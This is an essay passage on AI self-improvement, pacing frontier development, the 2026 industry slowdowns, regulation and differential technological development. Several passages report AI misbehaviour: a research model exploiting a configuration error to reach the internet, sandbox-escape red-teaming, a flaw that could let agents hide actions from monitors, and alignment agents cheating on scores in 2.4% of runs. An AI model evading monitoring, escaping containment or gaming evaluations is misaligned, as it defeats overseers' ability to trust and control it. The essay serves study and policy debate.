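Some algorithmic improvements also work only in very large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A here is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used in training. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T² however much the algorithms improve, so a cap on chips would also cap capability. Local opposition can block the power and buildings that chips need, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

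Another possibility is a growth spurt, in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each of which takes 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part to a tenth of its computing power reduces the total from 100 units to 55, but even cutting it to zero only reduces the total to 50. Progress accelerates until the other part takes up nearly all of the computing power still needed.

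A fixed wait for human approval at each doubling turns an explosion into ordinary exponential growth, although still a very fast one. With a three-month review added to every doubling in the four-year explosion, the doublings take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, 0.75 years and so on. Each takes at least three months, so the total time has no limit. The first ten doublings take six and a half years instead of four, and after that there can be at most four a year.

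### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Most of the evidence about b for present-day AI comes from the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 used coding agents that wrote and edited whole files. Anthropic also reports that the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

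OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart from an OpenAI report showing the median researcher's spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

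All these figures are self-reported, and none directly measures the speed of discovery. Code and spending are closer to inputs, since a company can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast. Surveys measure what engineers believe about their own productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An influential study of early-2025 tools found that they made experienced programmers slower.

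Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether the loop is self-sustaining, which means that AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many different tests of AI models. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so this number is 1.
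- The response of capability to efficiency. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
- The response of research effort to capability. Nobody has measured this well.

The unmeasured number must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If engineers have become four times as productive since then, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). At 15% a point, they would be about nine times as productive.

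Cunningham and colleagues conclude, from a calculation they call very rough, that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but is probably getting stronger. They also list an estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else gives a return to research of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The loop would then already be self-sustaining, if the fourfold gain is real. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point, below either threshold. Engineers' work is also only part of research. Their conclusion is therefore more likely right than wrong, but by a smaller margin than 9% against 15% suggests.

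Their 9% is also an average over more than a year, so it could miss a recent change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is better at building the next generation of AI. He can see data that outsiders can't, but his opening argument includes no measurement to support the claim, and the company he runs benefits if people believe its models are powerful.

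AI progress can be very fast without being self-sustaining, as long as companies keep buying more chips. In that case, freezing the supply of chips and researchers would make progress fade. Once progress is self-sustaining, AI would go on accelerating with the chips it already had, so a government that wanted to slow it down would have to restrict the research itself.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to a singularity. AI could become much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at medicine or engineering. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover something that speeds up everything else.

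### Companies that slowed down in 2026

If competition left no room for restraint, no leading company would give up time voluntarily. At least three slowdowns in 2026 test this:

| Who decided | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Release went ahead |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Both resumed, with tighter limits on internet access |
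| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects and product releases continued |

Holding back a finished model costs money and delays access for customers and rivals. It needn't slow the research behind the model, because the company's own staff can still use it and the feedback loop inside the company can continue. In April, in the middle of that period, Anthropic was already publishing results on how well Mythos Preview made research decisions. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by waiting.

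OpenAI's pause in September did affect the loop. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming.

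The eleven-day pause hardly delayed anything, but it changed the conditions under which training continued. It is unclear how much safer those conditions are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

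Anthropic's later delay, a six-week pause in pretraining, is longer and had not ended as of early December. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns basic abilities from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

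UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time.

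Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing, and it released new products nine days into November. But a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved something. The evidence supports a real delay, but its length is uncertain.

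A single company can therefore delay its work by weeks or months and still compete, but none of the three cases shows that it could delay for years. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A company whose investors share that concern will find a long pause hard to defend.

### An industry that agrees in words

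In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies looked "sort of paused". He compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no such formal agreement, so any of them could overtake at any time.

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of these companies had already written that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere at once, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

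On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In a prisoner's dilemma, such endorsements would change little, because every company does better by racing even though it would like a slower race. In an assurance game, the endorsements might persuade each company that the others will hold back too.

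But the statements left out who would slow down, when, and by how much. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists several obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump. The White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while its safety work continued. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion.

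Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blogger dismissed this in June as a promise the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would refuse. That is a fair prediction, but if all the leading companies made the same promise and could check each other, it would commit them to slow down together. They lack the means to check, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help.

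### What happens if only one country slows

Vinge argued that a ban only changes who gets there first. This assumes that the others would keep the same pace, but they may not if they learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. The laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, or buy similar data for less. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't do these things.

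Suppose China gains six months by following American companies, and those companies keep each new model to themselves for six months longer. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap with America stays roughly the same or widens. This helps only with the race between countries, since the American companies would still be developing models as fast as before.

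Limiting chips or automated research would slow development itself, and ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A rough calculation with figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggests why. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined growth of 12- to 15-fold a year. A company that gave up half its training compute once would lose only about three months. If it had to give up half every year, it would lose about three more months each time, and the lead would soon be gone.

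This weakens Vinge's argument without refuting it. The leader can slow down somewhat without automatically losing the lead, because the follower loses help at the same time. But the follower can also do its own research, and the estimate of a 13- to 14-month gap doesn't show how long the leader could stop before somebody passed it.

Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how long a slowdown needs to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks the slowdown will probably have to include China. He would pause AI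 research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Yet he puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, which at best only reaches the low end of the year or two he wants. By his own estimates, he therefore needs either China to slow down when America does or the two governments to reach an agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which would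 show whether he opposes any pause or only a unilateral one.

### Rules and agreements by force and reach

Governments could supply what companies lack, which is the power to make everyone slow down together. By the end of 2026 there were several instruments that might help, but they differ widely in whom they cover and whether anyone can enforce them:

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Force | What it could contribute |
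|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | Nobody | None | Evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow down |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' own promises | Confirmation that a company keeps its commitments |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | American companies that signed it | Voluntary | Similar checks at more companies |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Law | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
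| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Law, with fines and power over sales | Control over which models reach Europeans |
| US–China incident hotline | Two governments | Diplomatic | Faster warning when something goes wrong |

None of these lets anyone delay a training run against the company's wishes. The EU's powers come closest, because the Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. If the danger comes from AI building better AI inside a laboratory, a rule about sales can take effect too late. A company might also give up European customers for a while and carry on.

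Evaluators can't enforce an agreement to slow down, but they still matter because such an agreement works only if each side can tell whether the others are keeping it. OpenAI and China can't rely on a date that only Anthropic knows, but an evaluator with an employee's access could check it. thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

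Companies can also meet legal duties on paper without letting them guide decisions. thezvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions, and he thinks an unwilling company could probably game a required risk report without much difficulty. His objection applies to Amodei's proposal for a federal law, which would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. UA.News reports that the proposal would also let a regulator ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. That would give the law real force, but again only over release.

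The proposal would also regulate work inside AI laboratories, through a general duty to pace frontier development and a limit on how quickly AI can build its own successors. Under that limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to work on safety, alignment or security.

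There is even less coordination between states. The hotline between the United States and China is for reporting incidents, and neither government has used it to promise a slower pace. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, but China may see those controls as an attempt to win the race, which would make an agreement harder. Governments took some steps in 2026 towards being able to coordinate, but no state has yet slowed AI research at home or persuaded another to do so.

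### When a delay changes more than the date

A delay can change the outcome only if useful work that would otherwise have finished too late continues during it. If a company shuts its laboratory for six weeks and then resumes with the same plans and people, it meets the same risks six weeks later. OpenAI repaired its defences before training resumed, and Anthropic moved staff from capabilities to safety. Both delays therefore had some chance of changing the outcome, though nobody outside the companies can say how large that chance was.

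When a delay should come also depends on which work needs the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anybody in a significant way. Studying them to learn about today's risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is a good reason to save time for later alignment research, but a poor reason to put off legislation or diplomacy, which can take five years and don't need a powerful model to experiment on. Under a law with b above 0, waiting for better models to study leaves slow institutions less time.

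How much a delay changes the chance of disaster depends on how much work remains. Suppose the time researchers need to make advanced AI safe is equally likely to be any length from zero to two years, and the deadline falls within that range. Six more weeks raise their chance of finishing by about 6 percentage points, and six more months raise it by 25. If the range is zero to twenty years instead, the same delays add 0.6 and 2.5 points. Amodei's view is closer to the first case and Lifland's to the second, so they can agree on every fact about the race and still disagree about whether a six-week delay would help much.

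A speed limit works differently because it applies to every generation. If a company had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, it could build at most about four generations a year, however capable the AI became. With a 14-day wait, it could build 26. If each generation doubled capability, either rule would replace the explosion with exponential growth, but only the longer wait would leave people much time to examine each model. Companies could respond by making larger improvements in each generation, or by classifying ordinary research as safety work. If only some countries enforced the rule, companies elsewhere would also have a chance to catch up.

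## Changing which technologies come first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones come first. For example, Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to build the next one, but exempts safety work from the wait. Slowing other research relative to safety work could matter even if the total delay is small.

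Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Wen, 2024) quotes a version of the principle that Bostrom published in 2019. In it, Bostrom says people should hold back harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He says they should also speed up beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies.

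A technological determinist can accept most of this. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which says that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. This resembles the fixed tree of Barnett and colleagues, but they also think the order of inventions is roughly fixed, and Sandberg doesn't. He argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and that people build some of them long after they could have. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and earlier vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the New World. But nobody at the time was in a position to arrange this, so the example is better evidence that the order matters than that people can choose it.

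### Telling a protective technology from a dangerous one

Bostrom's version judges a technology by its effect on existential risk as a whole, which is very hard to forecast. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, make the task easier by starting from one specific risk and asking how other technologies could reduce it. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

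- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, for example, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with locks that need a code.
- Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing its source, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines and more secure software. He calls this approach "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

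These tests can give different results. Buterin mentions a scenario in which everyone wears a tag that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. If the tags reliably exposed anyone making a plague, Sandbrink and colleagues could count them as a defensive technology against that risk. Buterin rejects such systems because the authority that runs them may be the danger.

A technology can also be dangerous if it comes before one development and protective if it comes before another. Superintelligent AI seems dangerous if it arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. But Sandberg also reports the argument that a safe superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and advanced nanotechnology, and so should arrive before them. Someone who accepts both points would want to slow AI relative to safety research and speed it up relative to nanotechnology.

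### The odds of arriving first

Suppose a protective technology arrives at a rate of s per year and a dangerous one at a rate of d, independently of each other. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in any year and an average wait of ten years. When one of the two finally arrives, the chance that it is the protective one equals its share of the combined rate:

P(protective first) = s / (s + d)

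With s = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the protective technology comes first with a probability of one third. Doubling s or halving d raises this to one half, so either choice has a steerability of about 17 percentage points by the measure defined earlier. Further gains require larger changes. To reach 90%, s would have to be nine times d, so with d still at 0.2, protective research would have to be 18 times as fast as it was at the start.

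A protective technology is seldom useful on the day somebody invents it. Factories have to make the vaccine, or companies have to install the software. If this takes L years, the dangerous technology must also stay away for that long, which has a probability of e^(−dL). The chance of being ready in time is then s/(s + d) × e^(−dL). With L set at two years, the options are no longer equal:

| | s | d | Protective technology first | First by at least two years | Average wait for the dangerous one |
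|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 22% | 5 years |
| Protective research doubled | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 34% | 5 years |
| Dangerous research halved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 41% | 10 years |
| Both doubled | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 15% | 2.5 years |

Slowing the dangerous technology works better here because it also leaves more time to put the protective one to use, but it may be harder. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and much in demand. He counts the UN's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, issued before armies had used them in battle, among the successes. He adds that bans restrain open research and business more than the technology itself, since researchers want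 grants and companies fear lawsuits. So a ban that can't bring d to zero might still halve it.

Speeding up a chosen technology has some good precedents too. Solar panels fall in price by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11% of its original price. Public support paid for some of the early doublings, when solar power couldn't compete with fossil fuels. Cryptographers are developing encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's codes. Sandberg considers this a clear example of differential development. It is an unusually easy case, because the threat is well understood and almost everyone who has secrets wants to protect them.

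### When one discovery speeds up both

In the model, s and d are separate quantities that people can change one at a time, but a lot of research changes both. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to cause harm through misunderstanding, but also more useful, which brings in money for building a stronger one.

Suppose a project adds 0.05 to each rate in the starting case. The probability that the protective technology comes first rises from 33% to 37.5%, because 0.05 is a larger percentage increase in s than in d. If the protective technology must come at least two years earlier, the probability rises only from 22.3% to 22.7%. If the project instead adds 0.05 to s and 0.1 to d, both rates rise by half. The probability of coming first then stays at 33%, and the probability of coming first by at least two years falls to 18%. A project that speeds up both technologies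 makes protection more likely to come first only if it speeds up protection by a larger percentage than the danger. If protection needs a lead, even that may not be enough.

A protective technology can also depend entirely on the dangerous one. If nobody can develop it until the dangerous technology exists, no amount of spending can make it come first. Some safety research may be like this. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about today's risks, which implies that part of the protective work has to wait for the dangerous technology.

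Funders can choose projects with narrow effects. Some biologists deliberately make pathogens more transmissible to study them, and Sandberg notes the dispute over whether the knowledge is worth the risk of an accident. Better screening of DNA sequences ordered from suppliers would make misuse harder without creating a new pathogen. Sandberg concludes that differential development works best when a protective technology acts directly on the cause of the problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose good and bad effects are mixed and hard to predict. The approach is therefore less promising for AI as a whole than for particular pieces of AI research.

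### Vinge's search for a safer route

Long before Buterin, Vinge looked for a route to superhuman intelligence that might be safer than building a machine. He hoped intelligence amplification would be what Sandbrink and colleagues call a substitute. He thought it would probably be easier too, because human evolution had solved the hardest problems. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

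His programme asked computer scientists to treat work on interfaces and networks as seriously as work on AI. Besides the chess tournaments for human-computer teams, he suggested:

- programs for difficult search problems that would display the possibilities so that a person's intuition could guide the computer;
- art tools that would combine a machine's graphics with a person's taste, instead of only saving labour;
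- decision-support systems in which users guide the program as much as it guides them;
- team software that would separate each member's expertise from their ego and keep the group focused on its task;
- portable access to computers and networks, so that people wouldn't have to sit in front of a screen in one place.

He also discussed direct links between brains and computers.

Vinge noticed that companies were already working hard on portable access because it made economic sense. Billions of people now carry a networked computer in their pocket, but they probably would even if he had never written the essay. A programme changes the order in which technologies arrive only if it gets people to do work that the market would have left undone or done later. Vinge's more distinctive proposals, such as software that treats a team as a single organism, were better candidates for such work.

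Vinge's programme could speed up AI as well as intelligence amplification, because he expected advances in each to help the other. It would favour the human route only if intelligence amplification gained more, and he did not estimate which would.

He admits that he had hoped the discussion would produce some clearly safer approaches, and that it hadn't. He was sure only that people should consider these proposals and that they might provide more options. One reason for his doubt was that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", as one of his informal reviewers had pointed out. Another was evolved aggression, which still worried him in 2010. He thought that much of it was unnecessary in a modern society, where losers can copy the winners and join their enterprises, but an amplified person would still have the old instincts. A mind built from scratch might be kinder.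 Even the more equal version, in which the internet wakes up along with all of humanity, could be seen as a nightmare.

The danger of an elite depends partly on who can afford the technology and who controls it. Buterin observes that most of the leading brain-computer interface projects are proprietary, and he wants public funding for open alternatives. That could widen access, but it wouldn't reduce inherited aggression, and more people would have the power to act on it. Vinge's contrast with a mind built from scratch has also become less clear, because today's language models have no evolved instincts of their own but learn from enormous amounts of writing by people who do.

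His deeper worry was that people might not recognize themselves after the change, whichever route they took. Intelligence amplification might let them take part in the change, but it wouldn't remove this risk. He thought a mind that lives for thousands of years must keep growing to avoid only repeating itself, and once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves.

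Buterin nevertheless ends up close to Vinge's original hope. He would build AI as tools today, then use interfaces to shorten the feedback loop between people and machines, until superintelligence is a tightly coupled combination of the two. He sees this as a way to have superintelligence without taking power away from people. If the people were also linked to each other, the result would be something like a transhuman collective. But Vinge's doubts apply too, since Buterin's tests of defence and decentralisation don't measure whether an enhanced person is safe.

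### Protective research done by AI

AI could raise s sharply if it could do the protective research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They studied ten ways models misbehave, including lying under pressure, telling users what they want to hear and revealing private information.

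For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the new model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agent tried again. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

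For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate early test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released model on the same ten failures, but this does not show how it would do on other kinds of misbehaviour.

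Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers each had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

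The cost makes that plausible. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, although this leaves out the chips used for training. The agents also needed watching, because Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score or by hiding a step that broke the rules.

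These results are good evidence that s can rise for some kinds of alignment work, but they don't show whether it rises faster than d. An agent that can improve a safety score by reading papers, writing training code and trying again could probably do the same for a score in mathematics or programming, and AI companies already use agents to build their next models. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as fast, the chance that protection comes first would stay at one third. But if people still took two years to put the protection to use, the chance of being ready in time would fall from 22% to less than 1%.

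The kind of work also matters. The agents had clear scores to aim at, and Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks that have no clear measure of success and are hard for people to supervise. AI work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents noticed, even if no AI was trying to sabotage the research. A developer would then wrongly believe that the protective technology had arrived, and might stop holding back the dangerous one.

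The slowest necessary part also limits how soon safe AI can arrive. Suppose safe AI needs both measurable work and work that is hard to supervise. If the hard-to-supervise part still arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year and dangerous AI arrives at 0.2, the chance of finishing both parts before dangerous AI arrives is at most one third, even if agents finish the measurable part tomorrow.

A company can also change the balance by moving people. When Anthropic moved engineers from capabilities to safety, it probably both raised s and lowered d, at least inside the company. The number of transfers isn't enough to work out by how much, because that also depends on how many people were doing each kind of work before and how much AI was already doing for them.

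### Poor foresight and rivals who ignore the order

All of this assumes people can tell in advance which technologies to favour, but they have often been wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

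Waiting for better knowledge can make a technology harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this tension, which has been recognized since the 1970s. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers may depend on it. Sandbrink and colleagues reply that reordering can sometimes help even after a harmful technology has spread, as low-emission energy did long after fossil fuels. That works for harms that build up slowly, but it would be too late for a technology that could kill everyone the first time it went wrong.

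Sandberg thinks people can predict a technology's risks fairly well if they come from its defining feature, if the technology improves in small steps, or if it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. For example, physicists knew before anyone had built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. AI meets some of these conditions. Its abilities have often grown along fairly smooth trends, but an intelligence explosion would leave people little time to see what happens.

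A well-meaning group can still make the wrong choice if any one member can act alone. Suppose 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Sandberg points out that the same logic helps protective projects. If 20 funders each have an independent 5% chance of seeing the value of a good idea, there is a 64% chance that at least one pays for it. This is an advantage of speeding up protective technologies over banning dangerous ones, since a ban needs nearly everyone to comply, while a vaccine may need only one funder.

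A rival who ignores the order is harder to deal with. The critics Buterin found most persuasive told him that AGI might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. If so, they argued, people would have to slow down harmful technologies as well as speed up good ones. He partly agrees. He would make users of AI legally liable for the damage it does, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment an AI takes over, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he would want to be able to shut down most of the world's industrial AI chips for a year or two. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

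Liability would also partly answer Nielsen's question of how to align markets and institutions with differential development. A company can sell a more capable model, but much of the benefit of cleaner air or safer software goes to people who never paid for it. If people have to pay for the damage they cause, they have a reason to buy protection against it. Buterin admits that liability wouldn't cover armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster, and governments usually exempt their own armies from safety rules.

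Against such a rival, it matters which kind of protection comes first. A defensive technology works whether or not the rival cooperates, as a vaccine protects people from a virus no matter who made it, while a safety technology works only if the rival installs it. Most alignment research produces safety technology, so finishing it first would protect people only from the AI of developers who use it. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, teams skip precautions because precautions slow them down. An alignment method that barely slows development would be more likely to spread, and one that makes the product more useful would be more likely still, though that kind of research would also speed up both sides.

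## Whether early choices last

Steering a singularity matters in the long run only if its effects persist. A treaty or a delay can succeed in its own time and then stop mattering, just as a vaccine that arrives before a virus saves lives but may make no difference to the world a thousand years later.

Path dependence means that different starting points lead to different ends. Britain drives on the left and France on the right because of old decisions, and neither side is better. With convergence, different starting points lead to the same end. Countries adopted electric light at different times and under very different governments, but nearly all of them have it now. Barnett and colleagues describe a fixed tree of inventions, which is a claim about convergence. The claim could be right about which technologies people develop and still leave open who owns them.

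Path dependence needn't be permanent. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, then changed sides in one morning. Lock-in is the stronger case, in which some feature of society becomes very hard to change. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including one by the physicist Jess Riedel that requires a single ruling agency with unchanging values. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to speak of persistent path dependence, because rulers who will never change society have much the same effect whether or not they could.

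*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) answers the objection that all our effects on the distant future "wash out". An event escapes the objection if it could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and people can predict whether those effects are good or bad. A policy fails the last condition if the minister behind it knows that it matters but can't tell whether it will do good or harm.

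Many people who accept the objection make an exception for human extinction, which seems permanent. MacAskill doubts that extinction is so different. He thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, so anyone who considers it worth doing is already comparing one civilisation with another. The same is true of an AI takeover, which would probably leave a civilisation of machines behind. If people can judge that this would be worse than a human civilisation, MacAskill sees no strong reason why they couldn't also compare two human futures.

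### A society with two regimes

A small model gives an idea of how fast influence fades. A society is always in one of two regimes, A or B, and in each period it switches to the other with probability p. Let x be the chance that it is in A now. It will be in A next period if it is in A and stays, or if it is in B and switches:

next x = (1 − p)x + p(1 − x) = p + (1 − 2p)x

If x is one half, it stays at one half. Otherwise its distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p each period. After n periods, a society that started in A is in A with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^n, and a society that started in B is in A with probability ½ − ½(1 − 2p)^n. The difference is

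(1 − 2p)^n

This is the steerability of the later regime with respect to the choice of the first one.

| p | Influence left after 10 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 | Half of it gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 3 periods |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.13 | almost 0 | 34 periods |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 346 periods |

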